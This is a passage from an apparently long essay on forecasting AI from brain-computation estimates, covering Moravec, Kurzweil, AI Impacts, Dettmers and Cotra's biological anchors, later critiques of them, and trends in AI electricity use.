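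A machine that needed 10 terawatts would have been impossible to power in 2015, and Stiefel and Coggan's energy barrier rests on the same kind of claim. But that obstacle depends entirely on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, about 160 Titan X cards running at their rated speed would have matched it for $4 of electricity an hour, so the cost of electricity wasn't what prevented anyone from building a human-level AI in 2015.

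In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, even Jacob Cannell didn't think a 100-fold gap mattered much, because human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times more than the energy they use.

AI systems that are less energy-efficient than the brain already do skilled work. GLM 5.2 matched or beat human experts on 58 percent of a set of professional tasks while using about three times as much energy as the experts' brains. The gap is much larger for training, where a run of 10^26 operations on H100s uses about 27,000 times as much energy as a brain does in 20 years. Companies pay for such runs because they can run any number of copies of the trained model. Matching the brain's efficiency is a poor requirement for software in a data centre, though it is sensible for a robot that runs on a battery.

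### Moravec and Kurzweil

Earlier forecasters had mostly ignored watts and asked when people could afford a computer as powerful as a brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

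The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Hans Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second. He checked this against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which had just beaten Garry Kasparov and did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. That was a thirtieth of the whole-brain estimate, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brain to chess. Moravec had no independent measure of the fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

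Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. He put the power available to a typical AI program in 1998 at 5 × 10^8 instructions per second, which is 17.6 doublings short of that level. The main uncertainty was the growth rate, since computer power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, the 17.6 doublings would be complete in 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively.

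He estimated that the largest supercomputers would have enough power within a decade, but he based his forecast on the $1,000 machine because he thought nobody would spend a $20 million supercomputer on imitating one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

Kurzweil used a higher brain figure and faster growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he allowed 10^16 calculations per second to reproduce what the brain's regions do, and 10^19 to simulate every neuron and connection in detail. He fitted a curve with a rising growth rate to data from a century of computers. On that curve, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, and enough to match all human brains combined around 2049. He expected the software to arrive later than the hardware. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The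 Singularity is Near*, he expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing people in conversation that it is human.

The H100's price allows a rough check of Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware dates. Ho and colleagues put it at $30,000 in 2023, so $1,000 bought about 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, had converted Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so his forecast came true almost exactly on time. Kurzweil's was 300 times too high. His curve put a 2005 computer at about 5 × 10^10 calculations per second for $1,000, and that figure doubled about nine times in the next 18 years, whereas he had expected nearly 18 doublings.

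### Two very different answers in 2015

Grace also showed how much the date depends on what counts as affordable. A $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, while a business might pay $100 an hour for a skilled person. At $100 an hour, hardware matching Moravec's estimate became competitive in about 2009, and by 2015 it cost $3 an hour. Hardware matching Kurzweil's estimate would become competitive in about 2019. The roadmap's figures for brain emulation, from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, gave dates between 2027 and 2055.

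A month later she tried to avoid the problem of counting the brain's operations. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, used traversed edges per second, or TEPS, which measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network. Moving data is a major cost for large computers and brains alike, and spikes crossing synapses are easier to count than computations. The longer AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives

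0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The best computer of the time, Sequoia, managed 0.23 × 10^14, so one machine was already inside the range. A billion TEPS cost about 26 cents an hour, and at that price a brain's worth cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts assumed that the price would fall tenfold every four years. Bringing it down to $100 an hour would then take

Low: 4 × log₁₀(47) ≈ 7 years

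High: 4 × log₁₀(1,700) ≈ 13 years

Grace's post rounded the upper figure to 14, for dates from 2022 to 2029.

The price of TEPS has fallen much more slowly than the forecast assumed. In late 2025 NVIDIA reported a record of 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS on 8,192 H100s. If each chip rented for only $1 an hour, a billion TEPS would cost 2 cents an hour, a thirteenth of the 2015 price. The assumed trend would have cut the price more than 400-fold. A brain's worth of TEPS would cost $360 to $12,800 an hour, so the early end of the forecast had already failed. In *The cost of TEPS*, AI Impacts had warned that its trend was borrowed from FLOP/s, because nobody had measured TEPS for long enough to see one.

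Slow progress in TEPS didn't hold back language models, because they mostly multiply large, orderly blocks of numbers, while the TEPS benchmark follows scattered links in an irregular network. AI Impacts had noted that a machine with a different design might have a different bottleneck.

Also in 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a blog post. He argued that a single neuron resembles a convolutional network, the kind of AI model then used to recognise images, because its dendrites process signals before the cell fires. On this basis he estimated the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. He called this a lower bound because it left out learning, proteins and changes in gene activity.

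Two of his inputs look doubtful. He put the average firing rate at about 200 spikes a second, but Lennie's energy figures allow less than one. He also attributed almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, but wrote that the cortex carries out almost all of the brain's important functions. If both statements are true, the brain's total computation is a poor guide to how much computation is needed for the functions that people want from AI.

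For hardware, Dettmers started from 0.58 petaflop/s, the score of China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer on HPCG, a benchmark that depends heavily on moving data. Closing the gap, a factor of 1.9 million, takes 21 doublings. He gave a date of 2037 using Moore's law, 2053 if each doubling took 1.8 years, and 2078 if each took three. The 2037 date requires a doubling almost every year, faster than Moore's law in its usual forms. He thought a date after 2080 was more realistic, and later told a commenter that human-level AI was at least a century away.

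He was right that supercomputers would improve slowly. The best machine in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), China's LineShine, scores 22.00 petaflop/s, and it was still in first place in November (TOP500, 2026). Its score is 38 times Tianhe-2's, which means scores have doubled every two and a half years. His brain figure is still 49,000 times higher, and supercomputers will reach it around 2065 if the pace holds.

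Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt site of its Rubin AI chips at 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, about two-thirds of Dettmers's estimate for the brain. Using that rating instead of an HPCG score brings the parity date forward by about 15 doublings of computing speed. Ratings run higher than benchmark scores, but HPCG uses 64-bit arithmetic that AI doesn't need.

### How the dates turned out

| Forecast | Brain figure | Assumed growth | Predicted date | Outcome |
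|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss | 10 terawatts to match 10 watts | Doubling every 3 years | About 2135 | AI does some professional work at about three times the brain's energy |
| Moravec | 10^14 instructions per second | Doubling every 1 to 2 years | $1,000 machine in the 2020s | Roughly met in 2023, at 16 bits |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 calculations per second | Doubling about every year, and speeding up | $1,000 machine around 2023 | About 300 times short in 2023 |
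| AI Impacts | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS | Tenfold every 4 years | $100 an hour by 2022 to 2029 | About $360 to $12,800 an hour in late 2025 |
| Dettmers | At least 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s | Doubling every 1 to 3 years | 2037 to 2078, probably later | 49,000 times short in 2026 on his benchmark |

More accurate hardware forecasts didn't lead to more accurate AI forecasts. Dettmers was fairly accurate about supercomputers, but he expected deep learning to remain far from human abilities for a long time. One ability he cited was judging by sight how much water and sun an unfamiliar plant needs, which current models can do from a photograph. Kurzweil overestimated hardware progress by a factor of hundreds, but his expectations for AI in the 2020s were much closer to what happened.

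Dettmers called the idea that better algorithms would need less computation than the brain "rather arrogant", because evolution had optimised the brain for hundreds of millions of years and scientists didn't know how it learned. He also thought the idea was unfalsifiable, since nobody could test it until someone had built such an algorithm. For any one task, though, a researcher can run a program that does the task and count its operations. Programs can now do many skilled tasks with far less than 10^21 FLOP/s.

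### Were the early forecasters right for the right reasons?

Moravec and Kurzweil deserve some credit for expecting hardware parity around the 2020s, the decade when AI systems began doing a wide range of skilled work. Moravec's main claim was that AI improves as researchers get faster computers. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec was closer to the truth. The computers AI researchers had in the 1970s would have needed more than two days to produce one token from a language model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, even if they could have stored the model.

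By Grace's calculation, a computer matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power has cost less than a skilled worker since about 2009, but human-level AI did not follow. His estimate may have been too low, or the hardware may have been sufficient but the software missing. The date alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a forecaster who sees hardware reach the estimate without human-level AI following can always choose the first explanation and raise the estimate.

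The 2020s were one of several dates that Moravec's method produced for human-level AI. His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that engineers could close a millionfold gap in ten years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts how his estimate of the brain's computing power rose from 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. Meanwhile, his predicted date moved from the 1980s to about 2030. He made these changes because he had begun to base his estimate on the retina instead of a count of switching operations, and because he no longer expected governments to fund AI on the scale of the Apollo programme, which meant waiting for cheaper machines.

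The economist Robin Hanson (1998) raised the software problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on computing power. Those researchers worked on problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, which faster computers might not supply. Moravec replied that intelligence needed both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", but that computing power determined the pace of progress under the circumstances of the time.

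He then tried a simple model in which 1,000 researchers work while computing costs halve every year, and full AI arrives in year 20. Firing all but ten researchers and spending the savings on supercomputers would make the hardware available in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could make enough discoveries by then. So even in his own model, parity set only the earliest possible date, and the actual date also depended on how fast researchers could find methods that worked.

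The knowledge eventually came from training on huge amounts of text. Moravec had foreseen the basic arrangement. He expected factories to train robots on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers and then copy the results. But he underestimated the scale. A machine 1,000 times as powerful as his brain figure would do 10^17 operations a second, and a training run of 10^26 operations would take it

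10^26 ÷ 10^17 = 10^9 seconds ≈ 32 years

Finishing in three months would take a machine with about 130,000 times the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain. Companies built machines on that scale by spending billions of dollars, although he had thought even $20 million too much to spend on AI. The $1,000 brain-equivalent computer at the centre of his forecast contributed little to this. A forecast based on the computing power needed to run a mind leaves out the computation needed to train one, which Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate in 2020.

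## What went wrong when a careful forecast was anchored on the brain?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone could afford it. She wrote the draft, more than 200 pages with its appendices, for Open Philanthropy. To count as transformative, copies of the model would have to change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, raising economic growth from roughly 3 percent a year to roughly 30. Her median date was about 2050.

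Many forecasters now think the 2050 date is decades too late, and they disagree about where the error is. Nobody can tell yet whether the date is right, because 2050 is still far off and the economy isn't growing at 30 percent a year. But people can check the numbers used to produce it, only some of which came from the brain.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started from 10^15 FLOP/s, in line with Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. She then raised this tenfold, to 10^16, because she expected the AI designs of 2020 to be less efficient than brains.

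The penalty rests partly on a comparison of human technology with nature by Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report. He estimated that a dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over a week, while a person's kidneys use perhaps half a watt (a guess based on their share of body weight). He also estimated that artificial hearts are one to two orders of magnitude worse than real ones in energy use, and that an Nvidia V100 chip is worse than the brain by the same margin. Solar panels were slightly more efficient than leaves, but took about 10,000 times as long to recover the energy used to make them. In Cotra's summary, human technology is one to three orders of magnitude worse than nature in operation and three to five orders of magnitude worse in manufacturing.

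A computer can run faster or slower than a person, so she measures a model's speed in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second.

She also needed the number of parameters, because larger models need more training data. From the neural networks of the time, she assumed about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. A model running at 10^16 would then have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Her formula for training is

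training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

where F is FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, this is about a second, because every word is a test. If a model is learning to run a company, the results of a decision might take years to appear. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives

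10^16 × 32 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

Cotra used a range for each input instead of a single value, and her median for short horizons was about 10^31.

The brain figure enters this formula twice, through F and P, so raising it tenfold multiplies the training computation by 10^1.8, or about 63. Carlsmith's range for the brain figure spans four orders of magnitude, which widens to about seven for training computation. Krauss's and Moravec's forecasts were less sensitive to such errors because they used the brain figure only once.

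### The six anchors

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to guess how much computation advanced AI needs. Cotra used six, partly because she was so unsure about the horizon. She gave each a probability of being roughly right:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
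| Short horizon | Feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in human DNA | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives slightly different values, including 10^32 for short horizons and 10^37 for long ones.

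The lifetime anchor has the simplest arithmetic. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That was only about ten times the computation DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program, for around a million dollars. Cotra didn't believe it could be enough, because the models of the time needed far more experience than people do (AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes) and children inherit a head start from evolution. She added about three orders of magnitude for such reasons, which gave 10^27. She then ruled out any figure below AlphaStar's 10^23 and gave less weight to those between 10^23 and 10^27, arguing that some company would already have built a transformative model if it were that cheap. This raised the median to 10^28. Counting the brain's operations gives only 10^24, and the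 remaining factor of 10,000 comes from her judgements about machines and markets.

For evolution, she multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation in all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment. She took the typical ancestor to be like a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10^21 of them alive at once and each performing 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

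Some later accounts give 10^45 for this anchor, which is 10,000 times Cotra's figure. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a post its writer marked as an unpolished draft, started instead from the energy available to animals and reached upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, a little below her figure. That agreement supports her calculation, but it doesn't show that the amount of computation in evolution has much to do with training an AI.

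The genome anchor comes from the idea that evolution searched among short strings of DNA and never had to set each synapse separately. Human DNA holds about 750 million bytes, so a model might need to learn only about that many parameters, over long horizons. Cotra was sceptical because mice have genomes of about the same size. By the anchor's reasoning, a training run costing a couple of million dollars should have produced a small model that learns new video games as quickly as people do, but nobody had built one.

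She called the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, an ability that natural selection had tuned over generations lasting months or years. If engineers had to tune it in a similar way, they might need feedback over equally long periods. But she listed several ways around this, such as rewarding behaviour that usually turns out well later, or having a model build long plans from short steps of reasoning that it had learned separately.

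### From operations to a date

All these figures assume the methods of 2020. Cotra projected three trends to turn them into dates. As Epoch AI summarises them, better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

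The result was an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra also worked out a conservative and an aggressive version of her forecast. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists their probabilities for 2036 as 2 percent and 45 percent, compared with 18 percent in her best guess. The conservative version had a median of 2090, so quoting only "2050" leaves out much of her uncertainty.

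### Did algorithms improve faster than she expected?

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that nearly everything in the report held up except the rate of algorithmic progress. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared the assumptions in a later version of the model with data and projections from Epoch AI. Tom Davidson built that version in 2023, adding the effect of AI speeding up its own development, and got a median of 2043.

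Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. By Epoch AI's figures, it grew about 10.7-fold a year, because training computation alone grew 3.6-fold (coincidentally the same number) and algorithms improved 3.0-fold. Crox puts these figures into Davidson's model and gets 2030.

Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 to the goal as about 12 orders of magnitude. The wait is the number of orders divided by the orders gained each year:

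12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, this moves the date from 2042 to 2032. It explains a ten-year error, but Cotra's median was 2052. Part of the reason is that her trends after 2025 multiply to less than 3.6. Taking 2.5 years for the algorithms, they give

2^(1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5) ≈ 2.5-fold a year

At that pace, 12 orders of magnitude of growth take 31 years and end in 2051, almost exactly at her median. The match is partly luck, since she assumed that spending would grow faster before 2025 and that some of the trends would level off later. But it suggests that slow growth pushed her date into the 2050s more than any figure for the brain did.

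Algorithms account for most of the shortfall. Alexander gives Cotra's assumption for them as about 30 percent a year, which leaves a factor of 2.8 from spending and cheaper chips in her total of 3.6. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms make up about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. With the slower trends after 2025, their share falls to a little over half. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, which was impressive in 2020, but she didn't account for longer training runs.

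The algorithm figure came mostly from a study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation it took to classify images as well as AlexNet, a model from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress. She reasoned that large groups of researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark, whereas a transformative model would depend on progress in several skills that nobody could yet test together. Had she used the study's rate, 12 orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years instead of 22.

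Her caution was reasonable, but she adjusted in the wrong direction. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied by an order of magnitude, depending on the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains in image classification, but many remained for frontier AI abilities.

Cotra said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had "spent time on the wrong things". Two years after the report came out, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said the model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers instead of ranges for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. Using ranges would have made it much clearer how far the forecast date depended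 on them.

### Did the choice of anchor matter?

Alexander also defends the anchors. He writes that dropping all of them except the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. He adds that the differences between the horizon anchors matter little across 12 orders of magnitude.

The next table tests this by showing when effective compute would reach each anchor's median, starting from about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. It assumes growth never slows, so the later dates are only for comparison.

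| Anchor | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At 3.6-fold annual growth, moving from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one adds 13 years to the forecast. Correcting the growth rate removes less, about 10 years from the time needed to close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. The choice of a single anchor therefore matters a great deal, and the anchors seem unimportant only because Cotra's weighted average ended up near the middle one.

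In 2026, one of Alexander's critics made the related point that averaging estimates helps when they all measure the same quantity and each is slightly off. Cotra's anchors are rival guesses about what the relevant quantity is, and the truth may not lie between them. Even if two implausible guesses cancel out, that is no evidence for the guess in the middle. The critic also saw the inclusion of the nematodes as a sign that the process for choosing anchors had gone wrong.

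That criticism seems a little harsh, since Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10 percent weight and used it mainly to argue that some finite amount of computation would be enough. But the critic is right that there is no special reason to expect the average to be accurate. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important, because at 10.7-fold a year it takes about 13 years, instead of 23, to get from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor.

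### Kidneys and algorithms

David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*, blames the forecast's penalty for AI being less efficient than nature. He gives Cotra's estimate as about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, plus or minus one. Most of the evidence concerned things like dialysis machines and solar panels, which had little to do with how good AI algorithms were in 2020. The same comparisons would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

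This is a strong objection because the penalty was supposed to describe the AI methods of a particular year, and the gap between a kidney and a dialysis machine doesn't change when someone invents a better neural network. The V100 comparison is more relevant, but it measures how much arithmetic a chip does per joule, and Cotra needed to know how much arithmetic a good algorithm requires.

The effect on the date depends on where in the calculation the penalty is applied. In setting out the anchors, Cotra raised the model's running speed by one order of magnitude, less than the 2.5 orders that Schneider-Joseph quotes. Because speed enters her formula twice, this adds 1.8 orders of magnitude to training compute.

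| Penalty | Orders added to training | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order on running speed, as in her neural network anchors | 1.8 | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 2.5 orders added directly to training | 2.5 | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 2.5 orders on running speed | 4.5 | 8.1 years | 4.4 years |

At the growth rate Cotra expected, the penalty therefore probably accounts for an error of three to five years, which is significant but much smaller than the ten years due to growth. She also applied it unevenly. She added three orders of magnitude to the lifetime anchor but left the median for the evolution anchor as calculated, although she saw several ways engineers might do better than natural selection.

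The size of current models suggests that the assumption behind the penalty was wrong too, at least for the tasks they do well. At a little over a trillion parameters, the largest are about 300 times smaller than Cotra's transformative model. By her yardstick, that is roughly the brain of a mouse, which has about 10^12 synapses. In 2020 she wrote that her framework predicted models somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and that this didn't obviously conflict with what she saw. It's hard to write the same about models that do a good part of a software engineer's job. (A mouse is still better at getting around a kitchen.)

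Correcting the penalty for this and then applying the full correction for algorithmic progress would count some of the same improvement twice. A small model in 2026 can do what would have taken a much larger one in 2020 largely because algorithms have improved.

### Could any such method have worked?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that an AI will use computation differently from the brain, so we can learn very little from the brain's operation count about how many operations a machine will need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that Cotra's smooth trend for algorithms couldn't represent. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, he thought, people would look hard for better ones and probably find some sooner. He therefore expected AI earlier than she did, but he didn't offer a calculation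 of his own.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who relied on the report more than on any other forecast of its kind, replied that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She hadn't claimed that transformative AI would come from scaling up the methods of 2020. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific complaints about the method but defends it as a way to set limits on the date. If making today's kind of model bigger would be enough by some year, then transformative AI will probably arrive by then, and a better method would only make it arrive sooner.

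Karnofsky's reading of 2050 as a rough upper limit makes the report more useful and harder to refute, since an arrival in 2032 would not count against it. But Cotra published a probability for every year, including 8 percent before 2030, so she was making a claim about early dates as well as late ones. She even thought the model made early dates look too likely, because regulation or other obstacles might get in the way. She offered the median as a best guess, and people who planned around it were using it as she intended.

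Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the timing but wrong about the mechanism. No new kind of AI has displaced deep learning since 2020, and the relationship between computation and performance has stayed fairly regular. The main break in the trend came around 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Alexander doubts that this change was large enough to make Yudkowsky right about the mechanism.

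Yudkowsky replied that reasoning models were the sort of thing he had meant when he wrote in 2021 that a modest improvement within deep learning would be enough to upset the calculation. These models use much of their computation when they answer, and Cotra's forecast covered only training computation. Another participant in the debate estimated that the change provided roughly two years of progress at almost no cost, but thought the savings would run out because long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person.

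Yudkowsky has the stronger case about what he wrote, and the episode does show a gap in Cotra's model. It's less clear that the gap explains the error. Two years is a small part of the difference between 2052 and 2032, and a general expectation that somebody will find something better can't be turned into a date. His argument was a good reason to distrust Cotra's late median, but it would have applied equally to a median of 2035.

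One critic suggested that Cotra's forecast may have landed in the 2050s because such a date sounded respectable in 2020. The critic thought that if she had used the right rate for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the answer looked reasonable again. He didn't accuse her of dishonesty, but noted that her later revisions moved in the same direction as opinion around her. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. Alexander answered that she'd had little room to bias the algorithm figure, because hardly anyone had measured algorithmic progress. Neither can prove the point, but any forecaster weighing six anchors can easily arrive at a comfortable answer without noticing.

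### Which anchors fit the models of 2026?

Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so to test them against a newer model, we have to convert its training computation to the amount those methods would have needed. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^26 operations in 2026. That roughly matches Epoch AI's growth rate, which implies an increase from 10^23 operations in 2020 to about 2 × 10^26 in 2026.

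If algorithms improve threefold a year, matching that model with the methods of 2020 would take

10^26 × 3^6 ≈ 7 × 10^28 FLOP

The conversion is rough, since nobody has trained a model of 2026's ability with 2020 methods. Taken at face value, it puts the 2020 equivalent of a 10^26 training run above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, but about 140 times below the short-horizon median and 400,000 times below the medium-horizon median.

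The evaluator METR measures the time horizon of such models, which is the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Alexander, the time horizon was about six hours in early 2026 and was doubling roughly every five months.

Cotra and METR both use the term "horizon", but hers is how long it takes during training to tell a better model from a worse one, while METR's is the length of task a trained model can complete. Alexander confuses the two when he writes that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out because AI systems have moved on to tasks that take hours. If models trained largely on predicting the next word can complete six-hour tasks, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor. Cotra had allowed for this when she suggested that skills learned over short periods might carry over to longer ones. But reasoning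 models are also trained with feedback on longer stretches of work, so the true horizon is some mixture of short and long.

The evidence weakens the evolution anchor most. By Cotra's figures, all the nervous systems on Earth performed about 10^25 FLOP every second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP uses only as much computation as ten seconds of evolution. She had made the same point about AlphaStar, which by this measure should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Natural selection may still be a fair guide to how much computation a blind search for intelligence would take, but AI developers clearly aren't searching blindly.

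The lifetime anchor looks too low. Google's 2022 PaLM model used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the 10^24 a brain performs in growing up, yet it came nowhere near doing an adult's work. That counts against the idea that machines learn as efficiently as children. Cotra's adjusted median of 10^28 has held up better, though a 10^26 run now exceeds it after adjusting for better algorithms since 2020, and the economy is still growing at its usual rate. The adjusted anchor could still be right, because half of its probability lay above the median.

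The long-horizon anchor is weaker than it was in 2020, but the evidence against it is incomplete. METR's horizon measures the length of tasks that models complete half the time, and that success rate is too low for many jobs. Cotra's argument for long horizons was also mainly about learning new skills over months, as an employee does, and a model that has to re-read its notes at every step doesn't yet learn that way. Better evidence may come soon. If METR's horizon kept doubling every five months, it would grow from six hours to 1,800 hours, about a year of one person's work, by the middle of 2029. That is well before effective compute would reach the long-horizon median, which even at 10.7-fold growth wouldn't happen until 2035.

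## Do brain comparisons show whether electricity will limit AI scaling?

Electricity may well constrain AI in the next few years, but the brain's 20 watts can't be used to predict when or by how much. Cotra's forecast limited training runs by how much companies would spend, but electricity could run out first. Pessimists think AI wastes so much energy compared with a brain that power shortages will stop its progress. Optimists think the brain proves that enormous savings are possible, so AI's demand for power will collapse, or its abilities will jump, once engineers work out how to achieve them.

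### What goes into a power forecast

The average power of a training run depends on three quantities:

power = training FLOP ÷ (length of run in seconds × operations per joule)

Suppose a run of 10^26 operations lasts 100 days on H100s that sustain 0.3 trillion operations per joule, allowing for idle time and cooling. It needs

10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 3 × 10^11) ≈ 39 million watts

On Rubin chips, at 1.5 trillion operations per joule, the same run would need about 8 megawatts.

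In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, estimated how fast each of these quantities was changing. Training computation was growing four- to fivefold a year, and the efficiency of leading AI chips was improving by 40 percent a year. They expected companies to make their runs 10 to 20 percent longer each year. Combining the extremes gives

Low: 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.2) ≈ 2.4-fold a year

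High: 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.1) ≈ 3.2-fold a year

The published range is slightly lower, at 2.2- to 2.9-fold, partly because it is also based on extending the measured trend in training clusters' power use. The largest runs already drew more than 100 megawatts, and the forecast for 2030 was 4 to 16 gigawatts.

This calculation doesn't use the brain's power consumption, so the forecast would be the same if neuroscientists found that brains ran on 2 watts or 200. An estimate of the brain's computation, rather than its power use, could matter for predicting what a training run of a given size will be able to do, as it did for Cotra.

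Later records fit the calculation well. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year), according to separate Epoch AI data on each. The ratio of these rates gives a 43 percent annual improvement in computation per watt, close to the 40 percent that the forecast assumed.

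### Will there be enough electricity?

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Ostrovsky thinks a 10-gigawatt training run is possible by the end of the decade. That is more power than the largest US power plant can generate, which is about 7 gigawatts. Companies could spread a run across several sites, as Google DeepMind has already done to train models.

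Data centres of all kinds use around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The International Energy Agency expects that share to reach about 3 percent in 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that consumption will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or from an average of 55 gigawatts to 108. Consumption at AI-focused data centres is projected to triple over the same period, which is about 25 percent a year, half its 2025 growth rate.

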